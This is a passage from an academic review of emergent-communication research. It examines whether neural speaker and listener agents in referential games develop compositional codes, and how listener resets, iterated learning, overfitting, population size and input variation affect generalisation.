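Kharitonov and Baroni questioned even this advantage in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*. They wrote two codes by hand and trained only the listener. Each object had two attributes, x and y, with 31 values each. The compositional code sent x and then y. The entangled code sent x − y and then x + y, with both numbers wrapping round at 31 like hours on a clock. An object with x = 5 and y = 3 became the message 2, 8. Neither symbol alone gives x or y, but together they determine both.

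Listeners had three different tasks. The table shows the results for one of two recurrent architectures, and the other gave almost the same accuracies.

| What the listener must name | Unseen objects, compositional code | Unseen objects, entangled code | Training passes, compositional code | Training passes, entangled code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 97% | 8% | 5.3 | 20.1 |
| x − y and x + y | 6% | 97% | 20.1 | 5.5 |
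| Two other mixtures of x and y | 0% | 0% | 30.0 | 26.6 |

The listener learns fastest and generalises best when each symbol matches one of the answers it must give. In a second experiment, a listener locating points on a plane learned equally well whether the speaker sent ordinary coordinates or coordinates rotated by 45 degrees. Kharitonov and Baroni conclude that compositionality has no value apart from a task, and suggest that researchers might do better to aim directly for codes that are easy to learn and generalise well.

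They are right that the task matters. But in the usual reconstruction game, the listener has to name x and y, and the compositional code wins at that by 97 per cent to 8. This makes the results of Chaabouni and colleagues more puzzling, because their agents performed that task almost perfectly with entangled codes. The entanglement can't be arbitrary, and the codes presumably contain regularities that a recurrent network can use but the standard measures miss.

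### A test with a rare value

In *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, Auersperger and Pecina (2022) objected to choosing test objects at random. In a 100-by-100 world, agents who train on 90 per cent of the objects see each value paired with about 90 others. They argue that compositionality should matter most when a speaker has met a word only a few times, so Auersperger and Pecina let one value appear in just three training objects and kept the other 196 objects with that value for a separate test.

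Agents with the original architecture got 91 per cent of ordinary unseen objects right, but none of the objects with the rare value. Auersperger and Pecina also tried an architecture with a modified form of attention, a mechanism that lets a network focus on one part of a sequence at a time. It reached 98 per cent on ordinary objects and 42 per cent on those with the rare value. Its codes had higher positional disentanglement (0.71 against 0.32) and topographic similarity (0.83 against 0.53), but lower bag-of-symbols disentanglement. No run with low scores on both positional disentanglement and topographic similarity did well on the rare value. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary for good generalisation but not sufficient.

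The experiment does not establish that compositional messages are necessary for generalisation. The new architecture changed the networks as well as the codes, and the original architecture never succeeded, so either change could explain the difference. A control experiment points to the listener. When the researchers trained the original listener on a regular code written by hand, it still got only 44 per cent of the rare-value objects right. A smaller version got 81 per cent, and the modified listener got almost all of them. Auersperger and Pecina also computed their compositionality scores on the rare-value objects, whereas Chaabouni and colleagues used the training objects, so the two sets of scores describe different parts of a language.

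The test also requires more than recombination, because agents must learn a value from three examples. Auersperger and Pecina acknowledge that this may be too few for a neural network. Their results do show that high accuracy on randomly chosen objects is weak evidence of how well agents will handle rare values.

### Synonyms, word order and entanglement

Conklin and Smith (2023), in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks*, gave a different defence, arguing that the codes are compositional but the standard measures count variation as a lack of structure. Human languages have synonyms such as "loves" and "adores", and homonyms such as "bank". Basque allows several word orders. "Went" combines an action and a tense that a regular form like "goed" would keep apart. People can still combine all of these freely with other words. But topographic similarity falls when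 two messages use different words for the same thing or put the word in a different place.

Conklin and Smith measure synonymy, homonymy, word-order freedom and entanglement separately, on scales from 0 for a perfectly regular code to 1 for a random one. For the synonymy of a value such as "Ollie", they calculate how much the symbol in each position varies among messages about Ollie, then take the position where it varies least:

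synonymy(v) = min over positions j of H(sⱼ | v) ÷ log(number of symbols)

Conklin's thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), includes the full experiment. The agents played a reconstruction game with 15,625 sentences such as "Ollie loves Osgood", built from 25 subjects, 25 verbs and 25 objects. Messages had up to six letters. Average accuracy across three network sizes, with 20 runs each, was nearly 98 per cent on randomly withheld sentences and 73 to 82 per cent on a split designed to make the test combinations less familiar.

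Variation averaged 0.50 for the smallest networks and 0.69 for the largest, so the codes were far from regular but also far from random. Their topographic similarity was 0.21 and 0.14 respectively, but a perfectly regular code scored only 0.62 in this game. Early in training, the more regular codes generalised better. This relationship faded once the codes were regular enough to generalise well, which could explain why Chaabouni and colleagues found almost no correlation in their finished runs.

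There are two problems with calling all these codes compositional. Conklin and Smith treat successful generalisation as the sign of a compositional code, which rules out by definition the codes that Chaabouni and colleagues report. Their measures also don't distinguish synonyms from entanglement. In Code B, for example, the messages about red objects are aa and bb. Both positions vary as much as they can, so "red" gets the maximum synonymy score of 1. But aa and bb are not two words for red, because the object's shape determines which one the speaker sends.

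Free word order does not explain the lowest-scoring code described by Chaabouni and colleagues either. When they scrambled the symbols within each message, the listener got one attribute right only 2 per cent of the time and the other only 4 per cent, so order mattered.

*Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* accepts Conklin and Smith's argument and concludes that there was probably no real mismatch between humans and neural agents. The evidence supports a more limited claim, that low scores do not mean a code is arbitrary and that codes that generalise are much more regular than chance. Even in the small-network run with the freest word order, verbs tended to come first, subjects in the middle and objects last. But entanglement averaged 0.80 in the largest networks, so subjects, verbs and objects mostly shared the same positions, and those networks generalised at least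 as well as the small ones. This is consistent with the narrower finding of Chaabouni and colleagues that agents can generalise without giving each attribute its own symbols.

### From attribute lists to pictures

These were all reconstruction games, and the type of game affects the code. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication*, compared reconstruction with discrimination in a world of 216 objects. Topographic similarity differed significantly between the two games, but the paper's text and a figure caption contradict each other about which game scored higher. New listeners reconstructed objects better from messages developed in the reconstruction game, but they chose between two candidates equally well with messages from either game.

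The agents were also given the objects' attributes directly. Lazaridou and colleagues compared attribute lists with raw pixels in discrimination games. With attribute lists for everyday concepts, topographic similarity rose from 0.13 to 0.26 as the maximum message length grew from two symbols to ten. In the ten-symbol code, the messages for 32 per cent of mammals began with the same two symbols. Some of this structure would appear without training, because even untrained networks tend to produce similar messages for similar inputs.

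Each picture in the pixel games showed a single geometric object in one of eight colours and five shapes. The object's position and the floor colour also varied. The agents had to learn to see from the game's reward alone. With 20 candidates, they reached 94 per cent accuracy and a topographic similarity of 0.13. The beginning and end of each message gave the object's horizontal and vertical position. With two candidates, accuracy was almost the same, but the agents used only 13 messages and topographic similarity fell to 0.006.

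Lazaridou and colleagues then put the target in different places for the speaker and the listener, so its position was of little use in a message. In a version with five colours and five shapes, the agents used five messages, one for each colour, and ignored shape. Their accuracy was 90 per cent, as expected from communicating only colour. The distractor has a different colour in four rounds out of five, and the listener can guess correctly in half of the remaining rounds.

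They conclude that agents are more likely to develop structured language when their input is already structured. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of input structure, because the two kinds of game used different objects, and changing the number of candidates alone removed nearly all the structure in the language. Better evidence comes from the speaker's internal representation of the picture. In the five-colour game, a simple classifier could identify the object's colour from this representation 82 per cent of the time, but its shape only 47 per cent of the time. A speaker that has not separated shape from the rest of the picture will have trouble sending a message about it.

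Pictures also make the choice of test objects more important. In *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games*, Denamganaï and Walker (2020) used hearts that varied in horizontal position, vertical position and orientation, with eight values for each. They marked half of the values of each attribute and reserved hearts with two or more marked values for testing. Marked values alternated with unmarked ones in one split and formed a continuous block in the other. Both splits had 256 training and 256 test items.

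If position is the only thing that varies, the alternating split leaves small gaps throughout the picture, while the block split leaves a quarter of it empty. The choice of split made a large difference to the gap between training and test accuracy for agents who saw pictures, but not for agents who received one-hot symbols. This makes sense, because one-hot values have no neighbours, and renaming the values turns one split into the other. In a picture, a heart at an unfamiliar position may look much like one a few pixels away. Zero-shot results for pictures are therefore hard to compare unless the experiments withhold items in the same way.

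Like Chaabouni and colleagues, Denamganaï and Walker found no significant correlation between topographic similarity in training and accuracy on unseen items (0.136), this time in discrimination games with pictures.

### Test objects more complex than the training objects

*Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) tested agents on harder material than they had trained on. Agents trained with REINFORCE on pictures of one coloured shape were right on 86.5 per cent of new pictures of one shape, but on 45.5 per cent of pictures of two. For handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 86.9 to 25.7 per cent. For photographs, it fell from 85.8 to 30.9 per cent when all the distractors came from the target's own class. These tests used 100 candidates, so the agents still did far better than chance.

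Samiei and colleagues then let a speaker revise its messages before sending them. The speaker used its own message reader as a stand-in for the listener, which it could do because it had first learned a code by playing both roles itself. It adjusted its message generator, sometimes over hundreds of steps, until its messages picked out the target better. This raised accuracy from 47.6 to 55.9 per cent for pictures of two shapes and from 43.9 to 71.1 per cent for photographs from one class. To revise its messages this way, the speaker needs to see the distractors, which the ordinary speakers did not use.

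These results strengthen Auersperger and Pecina's warning about easy tests, but they don't settle the dispute over compositionality. Samiei and colleagues report no compositionality scores, so we can't tell whether more compositional codes would have generalised better. Describing two objects after training on one is also a different problem from describing a new combination of attributes. A speaker with a compositional code could in principle describe two objects by repeating the pattern it uses for one, but these agents had trained with messages of only three or four symbols and had never needed to repeat a pattern. After the speaker revised its messages, some messages kept most of their original symbols and gained one, while others changed completely.

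## New listeners as a pressure towards learnable codes

When Chaabouni and colleagues trained new listeners on finished codes, the listeners usually learned the more regular codes faster. In an ordinary game, the speaker doesn't benefit from this because it keeps the same listener throughout training. Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, changed this by repeatedly replacing the listener with an untrained one, so a speaker whose code was hard to learn would keep losing rounds.

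### Resetting the listener

Their discrimination game had 32 objects, in eight colours and four shapes. The speaker sent two symbols from an alphabet of eight, and the listener chose among five candidates. Both agents learned by REINFORCE, with a bonus for variety.

With a compositional code for this game, a new listener has to learn 12 meanings, one for each of the eight colours and four shapes. Each colour comes up in one round in eight on average, and each shape in one round in four. With a holistic code, the listener has to learn 32 whole messages, each of which comes up in only one round in 32. Partial knowledge also helps more with a compositional code. A listener that had learned only the colour symbols would pick the target about 82 per cent of the time, because in two rounds out of three no distractor has the target's colour. The speaker therefore starts winning sooner with messages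 that follow a pattern, and REINFORCE makes those messages more probable.

Li and Bowling first tested whether compositional codes were easier to teach. They wrote one perfectly compositional code and made 100 others by shuffling its messages among the objects, which lowered average topographic similarity to 0.13. New listeners learned the compositional code much faster.

In the reset condition of the main experiment, each speaker trained with 50 listeners in a row, for 6,000 steps each. In the control condition, the speaker kept one listener for all 300,000 steps. Li and Bowling ran each condition 1,000 times, and in both the agents ended up winning about 97 per cent of rounds. Topographic similarity rose to 0.59 with resets and fell to 0.51 without them. The researchers also froze the speakers at intervals and trained 30 new listeners on each code. Over time, the codes from the reset condition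 became easier to learn, while those from the control condition became harder.

The average gain was modest, but some codes were very regular. In one code with a similarity of 0.97, the first symbol gave the colour and the second gave the shape. The only exception was that yellow circles had a different symbol for "circle" from other circles. The most structured code from the control condition scored 0.83 and used the same message for green and pink triangles.

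Resets also lead the speaker to try other messages. Each time a new listener arrived, the success rate fell to 20 per cent, which is chance. With so little reward coming in, the bonus for variety had more influence on the speaker's updates. Li and Bowling think this allows the speaker to give up an established convention. When they halved the bonus, the resets showed no effect.

The researchers expected a group of listeners with different amounts of experience to work even better, but it worked less well. With two listeners replaced in turn, success fell only to about 55 per cent at each replacement, and similarity reached 0.57. With ten, success fell to about 82 per cent and similarity stayed around 0.56. Replacing all the listeners at once brought similarity back to 0.59 for both group sizes. The abrupt disruption therefore seems to matter as well as the need to teach. It is unclear how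 much a burst of exploration would achieve without replacing the listener.

### Resetting the speaker as well

Li and Bowling's speaker taught its code many times but never had to learn it from anyone. In iterated learning, a method from research on language evolution, each generation learns its language from a limited sample of the previous generation's. Ren and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks, in a discrimination game with 64 objects (two attributes with eight values each). They ran it for 80 generations, each starting with an untrained speaker and listener and going through three phases:

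1. **Learning.** The new speaker trains briefly on pairs of objects and messages produced by the previous speaker. The new listener then practises with the new speaker.
2. **Playing.** The two agents play the game, and both learn from the reward.
3. **Transmission.** The speaker describes the objects, and its messages become the training data for the next generation.

The learning phase favours regular codes, but the easiest code to learn uses the same message for everything. The playing phase is there to remove ambiguous codes like this one. Of the 256 ways to assign messages in the four-object world, 232 are ambiguous because they give at least two objects the same message.

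The learning phase has to be short. When Ren and colleagues trained a speaker on an irregular code, the topographic similarity of the speaker's own messages first rose above that of the code and then fell back to it, as the speaker learned the irregular details. A speaker that stops early therefore uses a more regular code than the one it was taught. If playing the game favours neither kind of code, the expected similarity ρ should never fall from one generation's training data D to the next:

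E[ρ(Dᵢ₊₁)] ≥ E[ρ(Dᵢ)]

The results fit this account. With 100 rounds of learning per generation, hardly anything passed from one speaker to the next, and similarity averaged 0.20 over the last ten generations. Similarity was 0.94 with 2,000 rounds and 0.84 with 8,000.

Ren and colleagues also withheld some of the 64 objects from training and measured accuracy on them.

| Agents reset in each generation | 8 objects withheld | 16 objects withheld | 32 objects withheld |
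|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.2% |
| Listener only | 9.4% | 15.2% | 11.6% |
| Speaker only | 59.8% | 28.0% | 21.0% |
| Both | 84.7% | 75.5% | 55.8% |

Resetting only the listener, as Li and Bowling did, raised topographic similarity but only slightly improved accuracy on new objects. The large gains came only when a new speaker had to learn the code from examples. This comparison somewhat favors the speaker, because it learned from correct answers while the listener learned only from rewards.

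In Ren and colleagues' experiments, topographic similarity correlated at 0.93 with accuracy on withheld objects across settings with different amounts of learning. Chaabouni and colleagues found almost no such relationship in 2020, but the entangled codes that generalised well in their experiments came from much larger worlds. With only a few dozen training objects, a nearly compositional code may be the only kind that generalises. Ren and colleagues also included settings with far too little learning, which lower both similarity and accuracy and so strengthen the correlation.

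### How a listener overfits to its speaker

Frequent resets keep the listener from getting too used to one speaker. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, explain why this might matter by splitting the training loss into two parts. In a reconstruction game, the listener reads a message m and assigns a probability q(x | m) to each object x. Both agents try to minimise the average of −log q(x | m), where x is the true object. For any given speaker, Bayes' rule gives the best possible listener:

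q*(x | m) = p(x) π(m | x) ÷ Σ p(x′) π(m | x′)

Here p(x) is how often the object occurs, π(m | x) is the probability that the speaker describes it with m, and the sum runs over all objects x′. Since −log q equals −log q* plus log(q*/q), the average loss is

L = H(X | M) + average over m of KL( q*(· | m) ‖ q(· | m) )

The first term is the information loss. It measures how much uncertainty about the object remains after a perfect listener has read the message. The second is the co-adaptation loss, which measures how far the actual listener is from the perfect one. (KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.)

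In the earlier world of four coloured shapes, if the speaker communicates only colour, even a perfect listener has to guess between circle and square, so the information loss is one bit and the co-adaptation loss is zero. If the speaker uses Code A, the information loss is zero, but a listener that has learned only its colour symbols still loses one bit, all of it co-adaptation loss.

Code A and Code B are both unambiguous, so their information loss is the same. Any pressure on the speaker to choose the more learnable code must therefore come from the co-adaptation loss, and that pressure disappears as the listener approaches perfection on the training objects.

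Rita and colleagues trained agents on only 4,000 objects from a world of a million, in which each object had six attributes with ten possible values each. They estimated the two losses by freezing the speaker and training a fresh listener on its messages. The information loss fell almost to zero for both training objects and new ones, so the speaker was giving new objects distinct messages. The co-adaptation loss fell for training objects but rose for new ones. The listener had overfitted, learning to interpret the messages it trained on but not others from the same speaker. Such a listener can interpret familiar messages whatever their form, so the speaker is under little pressure to make them regular.

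The researchers then tried to prevent the overfitting. They used standard regularisation methods such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small. They also removed layer normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network. Most drastically, they reset the listener after every update of the speaker and retrained it for a limited time.

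| Listener | Accuracy on new objects | Topographic similarity | Co-adaptation loss on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained continuously, as usual | 58% | 0.22 | 4.64 |
| Dropout | 64% | 0.24 | 4.86 |
| Weight decay | 72% | 0.25 | 4.29 |
| Weight decay, no layer normalisation | 87% | 0.30 | 2.12 |
| Reset, retrained until validation accuracy stops improving | 95% | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| Reset, retrained for the best fixed number of steps | 95% | 0.42 | 0.97 |

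Accuracy here is the average share of attributes that a separate, newly trained listener got right. The gains therefore come from better messages, not just from a partner that interprets them better. Regularising the speaker did not bring similar improvements.

As in the experiments of Ren and colleagues, an intermediate amount of listener training worked best. A listener retrained for fewer than 50 steps had learned too little, and one retrained for more than 250 steps overfitted. The usual continuously trained listener did about as badly as the worst overfitted ones. When the speaker trained on the information loss alone, without the co-adaptation loss, accuracy on new objects was 15 points lower than when the two losses had equal weight.

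Rita and colleagues conclude that controlling overfitting makes the agents' languages compositional. A similarity of 0.42 supports only the weaker claim that the languages become more structured, although even a perfect code might score well below 1 in this game. The researchers also suggest that earlier work found no link between compositionality and generalisation because all its agents were overfitted and had similar scores. This can explain only part of the earlier result, because the accurate codes in at least one of the 2020 settings varied widely in topographic similarity.

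The method also improved generalisation in discrimination games with photographs, most when training data were scarce. With one hundredth of the training pictures from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, accuracy rose from 39 to 69 per cent. But the gains with photographs did not come with higher topographic similarity, so the evidence that a less overfitted listener leads to more structured messages comes from the experiments with lists of attributes.

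### Larger populations

Giving every agent many partners might keep listeners from adapting too closely to one speaker. Larger groups of people seem to develop more systematic languages, including in a laboratory experiment with 150 participants. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022) reports that neural agents, like people, learn compositional languages more easily, but do not consistently show the effect of group size.

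In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) tested populations of up to 50 speakers and 50 listeners, paired at random. The listener had to find the speaker's photograph among 1,024 candidates, taken from CelebA or from ImageNet, a large collection of pictures of animals and objects.

| Training | Accuracy on new faces | Accuracy on new ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
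| One pair, average of ten runs | 89.0% | 96.1% |
| One pair, best of ten runs | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| 10 pairs | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| 50 pairs | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| 50 pairs, with imitation | 92.8% | 96.7% |

The best of ten single pairs is a fair comparison for the population of ten, because an experimenter could train ten separate pairs with roughly the same resources. By this standard, larger populations had no reliable advantage. They did better when groups of speakers periodically copied their most successful member.

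In an appendix, the researchers added Li and Bowling's resets to the game with faces. For a single pair, accuracy on new faces rose from 89.0 to 92.2 per cent, and the accuracy lost to noise in the pictures fell from 37.9 to 18.3 per cent. Resets had no consistent benefit in populations and did not make the codes easier for new listeners to learn in any condition. But this is a weak test of repeated teaching. The resets came every 51,000 steps in runs of at most 300,000, so a speaker met at most five replacements, compared with 49 in Li and Bowling's experiment. In the populations, each reset replaced only one listener out of 10 or 50.

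*Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication* (Michel, Rita and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical reason why increasing population size alone may not help. In a standard population, every listener trains with every speaker, so all listeners have the same best response, which is to apply Bayes' rule to the average of the speakers' codes. With such listeners, the speakers' objective has the same form however many speakers there are. The speakers do not need to agree on a code, because the listeners can learn several codes at once as long as no message means different things in different codes.

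Michel and colleagues therefore paired each listener with one speaker and trained it only on that speaker's messages. The speakers still earned rewards from other listeners, so they had to send messages that those listeners could understand without having learned their code. The researchers arranged 20 pairs in a ring and trained each pair with its two neighbours. In a game with photographs, accuracy between agents that had never interacted rose from 5 per cent under standard training to 96 per cent. In a game with lists of attributes, it rose from 8 to 40 per cent.

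Under the new method, larger populations also developed more structured languages. Topographic similarity was about 0.10 higher with 20 pairs than with 5, whereas in fully connected populations under standard training it was about 0.30 with either 3 or 20 pairs. Letting listeners learn from other speakers even a tenth of the time reduced topographic similarity. This supports the idea that listeners cancel the benefit of a larger group by adapting to the speakers.

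Larger populations can also develop more structured codes when their agents differ. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2022) found no benefit from larger populations when all agents learned at the same speed. When the researchers varied the speeds in a small population, codes were more structured if speakers learned fast and listeners learned slowly. In populations with randomly assigned speeds, topographic similarity rose by an average of 22 per cent as the number of speakers and listeners grew from 2 to 20 each. The researchers suggest that larger groups are more likely to include very slow listeners, which force the speakers to use regular codes. This fits the overfitting account, since a slow listener takes longer to become perfect on the training objects. But the correlation between population size and similarity was only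 0.21, and even the largest populations did not beat the best small one, whose speeds the experimenters had chosen.

Turnover in a population does not guarantee a learnable code either. Dagan, Hupkes and Bruni (2020), in *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games*, trained 16 speakers and 16 listeners on pictures of simple shapes and replaced a quarter of them every 5,000 steps. They tried removing random agents, the oldest agents, or those that had learned most slowly early in their training. Only the last policy produced codes that new listeners learned more easily. As in Li and Bowling's larger groups, most listeners at any time already understood the speakers, so newcomers may have had little influence.

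Dagan and colleagues got their best results when the agents' network designs could evolve. They replaced the slowest learners with new agents that used a slightly altered version of the best agent's design. Speakers in these populations agreed more closely, and their codes had higher topographic similarity. Part of the gain in learning speed came from better learners, because the evolved listeners also learned faster when trained from scratch with an untrained speaker. But they did even better with a speaker from the evolved population, so the code had improved too.

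Recent work suggests that agreement among agents and structure in their messages respond differently to population size. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) reports that populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents converged to about the same success and degree of shared convention, although the larger ones took longer. In *Drawing with Strangers* (2026), agents communicated through sketches, and larger populations produced sketches that were easier for agents from other populations to understand. However, outsiders could understand a sketch because it resembles its subject, even if it has no reusable parts.

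### Frequent and rare meanings

Most of these experiments present all objects equally often, whereas people talk about some things far more than others. De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, studied how this imbalance affects iterated learning. Their model has no referential game. A tutor teaches a pupil, who becomes the tutor of the next pupil, and so on for 50 generations. Each meaning is a list of 16 binary properties, such as large or small, and each signal is a string of 16 binary symbols. The pupil learns from only 320 of the tutor's 65,536 meaning-signal pairs. It also practises turning other meanings into signals and back, which discourages it from using one signal for several meanings.

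When all meanings were equally common, the language became fully compositional and unambiguous within about 20 generations, and pupils reproduced it exactly. De Ponte and colleagues then made the frequencies of the meanings follow Zipf's law, which also describes word frequencies in human languages. The second most common meaning occurred half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The most common meaning accounted for about 9 per cent of the examples.

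The language as a whole still became almost fully compositional by about generation 30, but the signals for the most common meanings lagged well behind. A pupil meets a common meaning often enough to memorise an irregular signal for it. The signal for a rare meaning is likely to survive only if pupils can work it out from the rest of the language. De Ponte and colleagues compare this with English, where the very common verb "to be" is irregular ("am", "were") and the rarer "to research" is regular. The parallel is imperfect because even the signals for the most common meanings in the model eventually became almost regular, whereas "to be" has stayed irregular.

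Uneven frequencies had a very different effect when the researchers applied them to individual properties. The most common property was present in half of the meanings, the second most common in a quarter and the sixteenth in about 3 per cent. Pupils almost never reproduced their tutor's signals exactly, and the language remained unstable for all 50 generations. The common properties still tended to get reliable symbols of their own, but the rare ones did not, probably because pupils so seldom saw meanings that had them. Auersperger and Pecina's agents had similar trouble with a value that appeared in only three training objects, although their experiment involved no new generations.

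## Photograph games in which agents could also describe random noise

Resets, larger populations and uneven frequencies change who learns a code or how often each meaning comes up. Input variation instead removes details that the speaker and listener could otherwise talk about. An early test of this idea used photographs and single-symbol messages. Such messages, like Lewis's lantern signals, can't be compositional, so the test could show only whether a symbol stood for a kind of thing, such as a beaver, or for an accidental feature of one picture.

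### The same photographs or different ones

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) collected 100 ImageNet photographs of each of 463 everyday concepts, such as cats, apples and cars. In each round of their first game, a program drew two concepts and one photograph of each, and made one photograph the target. The speaker saw both photographs, always with the target first, and sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The listener saw the same two photographs in random order and chose one. Both agents learned from the reward using REINFORCE.

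The agents received each photograph as a list of numbers rather than as raw pixels. These numbers came from VGG, a vision network already trained to classify ImageNet pictures, and in most settings were the 4,096 values of a layer near its output. Layers this late tend to reflect what kind of object a picture shows, so the agents had information about concepts from the start.

In the second game, the speaker and the listener saw different photographs of the same two concepts. If the target was a dog, the speaker might see a Chihuahua and the listener a Boston terrier. This change draws on the idea from game theory that players can coordinate only on common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. If the speaker's dog is standing on a bright lawn, the listener doesn't know about the lawn, so a symbol for it wouldn't help the listener identify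 the target. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore expected the agents to describe general properties of dogs instead.

The agents still won at least 92 per cent of rounds. To find out what the symbols meant, the researchers grouped the concepts by the symbol the speaker used most often for each, and compared the groups with 20 broad categories, such as mammals and weapons. Purity is the share of concepts that belong to the most common category in their group. A symbol used for guns, bayonets and cows would have a purity of two thirds. The researchers also calculated the purity that randomly assigned symbols would give.

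The experiments used two speakers. The "informed" speaker was built to combine the two pictures' vectors number by number, while the "agnostic" speaker was a generic network.

| Speaker and vocabulary | Rounds won: same, different photographs | Purity: same, different | Points above chance: same, different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, 100 symbols | 100%, 100% | 41%, 45% | 23, 21 |
| Informed, 10 symbols | 100%, 100% | 32%, 37% | 17, 19 |
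| Agnostic, 100 symbols | 99%, 92% | 19%, 23% | 15, 7 |
| Agnostic, 10 symbols | 99%, 98% | 21%, 28% | 15, 12 |

Purity rose slightly, as Lazaridou and colleagues say they had expected, but its chance level also rose, and the margin above chance shrank in three of the four settings. Human labels had a much larger effect. When an informed speaker spent half of its training learning to name photographs, purity reached 70 per cent, 37 points above chance.

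The results also suggest that some symbols did not simply name the target. Most of the agnostic speakers used only two symbols. If these had labelled the target alone, for example as "living" or "non-living", they would have identified it only when one picture showed a living thing and the other did not, which can happen in at most about half of the rounds. The listener would have had to guess in the others, so the agents could have won no more than about 75 per cent of rounds. The two-symbol speakers won 99 per cent when speaker and listener saw the same photographs and 92 per cent when they saw different ones, so their choice of symbol must have depended on the distractor too.

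Lazaridou and colleagues saw a rough division between living and non-living things in the two-symbol codes, but agents that only compared the two pictures would produce the same pattern. If one symbol meant "the more animal-like picture" and the other "the less animal-like picture", most animals would usually get the first symbol, and purity would be above chance.

### Looking at the agents' representations

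In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated both games with the same 463 concepts, VGG features and informed speaker, and a vocabulary of 100 symbols. They trained 100 pairs of agents on each game, each pair with a different random seed, which set its initial weights. They studied how the agents represented the photographs instead of studying the symbols.

Each agent begins by converting the VGG vector of a photograph into a shorter vector of its own. One can't compare these vectors directly across agents, because the numbers in them have no shared meaning. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares similarities instead. Take a set of photographs and let aᵢ be the speaker's vector for photograph i and bᵢ the listener's. For every pair of photographs, compute how similar the two are for the speaker and how similar they are for the listener.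 The score is the correlation between the two lists:

RSA = rank correlation, over all pairs i, j, between cos(aᵢ, aⱼ) and cos(bᵢ, bⱼ)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. A score near 1 means the agents agree about which photographs are alike. Replacing one agent's vectors with the VGG vectors in the same calculation shows how well the other agent has kept the similarities in its input. Bouchacourt and Baroni used 4,610 new photographs, which make more than ten million pairs.

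They expected all the scores to rise during training. The VGG vectors already placed similar objects near each other, so the agents could have kept that arrangement. The table gives the averages at the end of training. A run counts as successful if the agents won at least 80 per cent of validation rounds.

| Game and outcome | Runs | Speaker and listener | Speaker and input | Listener and input |
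|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs, successful | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same photographs, failed | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different photographs, successful | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different photographs, failed | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Successful agents agreed closely with each other, but not with the input, about which images were similar. Two photographs of avocados, for example, had a similarity of 0.82 in the VGG vectors but −0.27 for the speaker and −0.59 for the listener. A cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input, but 0.94 and 0.95 for the agents.

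Photographs of the same concept were less alike for the speaker than in the input. Their similarity was 1.94 standard deviations above the average for all pairs in the input, but only 0.57 for the speaker after training on the same photographs and 1.07 after training on different ones. A harmless explanation would be that the agents had stopped distinguishing one dog from another, since no round required it, but then these photographs should have become more alike. Photographs from the same broad category became slightly more alike in the different-photograph game, from 0.61 to 0.75, but less alike in the same-photograph game, where the figure fell to 0.30.

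Only 19 of 100 runs succeeded with different photographs, so this variation made the game much harder to learn. The failed runs give mixed evidence for the idea that agents must drift away from their input to communicate. The four pairs that failed with the same photographs stayed closer to the input than the successful pairs, but those that failed with different photographs ended up slightly further away.

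### Testing the agents on noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni suspected that the agents were comparing low-level properties of the two pictures. They tested this by replacing the photographs with vectors of random numbers, scaled to the same length as the training inputs. These vectors depict nothing, so agents that relied on recognising objects such as beavers or bayonets should have done no better than chance. They also tested each pair of agents on the game it had not trained on.

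| Training | Test: same photographs | Test: different photographs | Test: noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Chance is 50 per cent. The figures come from the best run of each game, so the 83 per cent for different photographs does not represent a typical run. Even the agents trained on different photographs did better with noise than with the kind of pictures they had trained on.

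Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents had extracted no information about concepts in either game, but the noise result does not quite establish this. It shows that the code can work when there are no concepts to describe, but any rule for ranking vectors, including one that ranks photographs by how animal-like they are, will also rank two random vectors. The noise test also gave both agents the same vectors, since unrelated random vectors would have left them nothing to agree on. The scores when the agents saw different photographs suggest that they did use some information about concepts, because an accuracy of 83 per cent, or even 72 per cent, is possible only if the agents respond to something that photographs of the same concept tend to share.

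In another test, the researchers showed the speaker 1,000 pairs of noise vectors twice, with a different member of the pair as the target each time. The speaker's preferred symbol changed for more than 99 per cent of pairs. Bouchacourt and Baroni take this as a sign that the speaker was comparing the two inputs rather than describing the target alone. But a speaker that gave each target its own description would also change its symbol when the target changed. If it assigned all 100 symbols to targets at random and equally often, its symbol would change 99 per cent of the time. Keeping the target and replacing the distractor would have been a clearer test. The success of the two-symbol speakers in the original experiment is stronger evidence of comparison, because describing the target alone could not explain it.

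### Why different photographs were not enough

Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that the agents had become attuned to low-level differences between pictures. They did not test which features of the game made this possible, so the explanation that follows is an inference from the rules of the game and the design of the agents.

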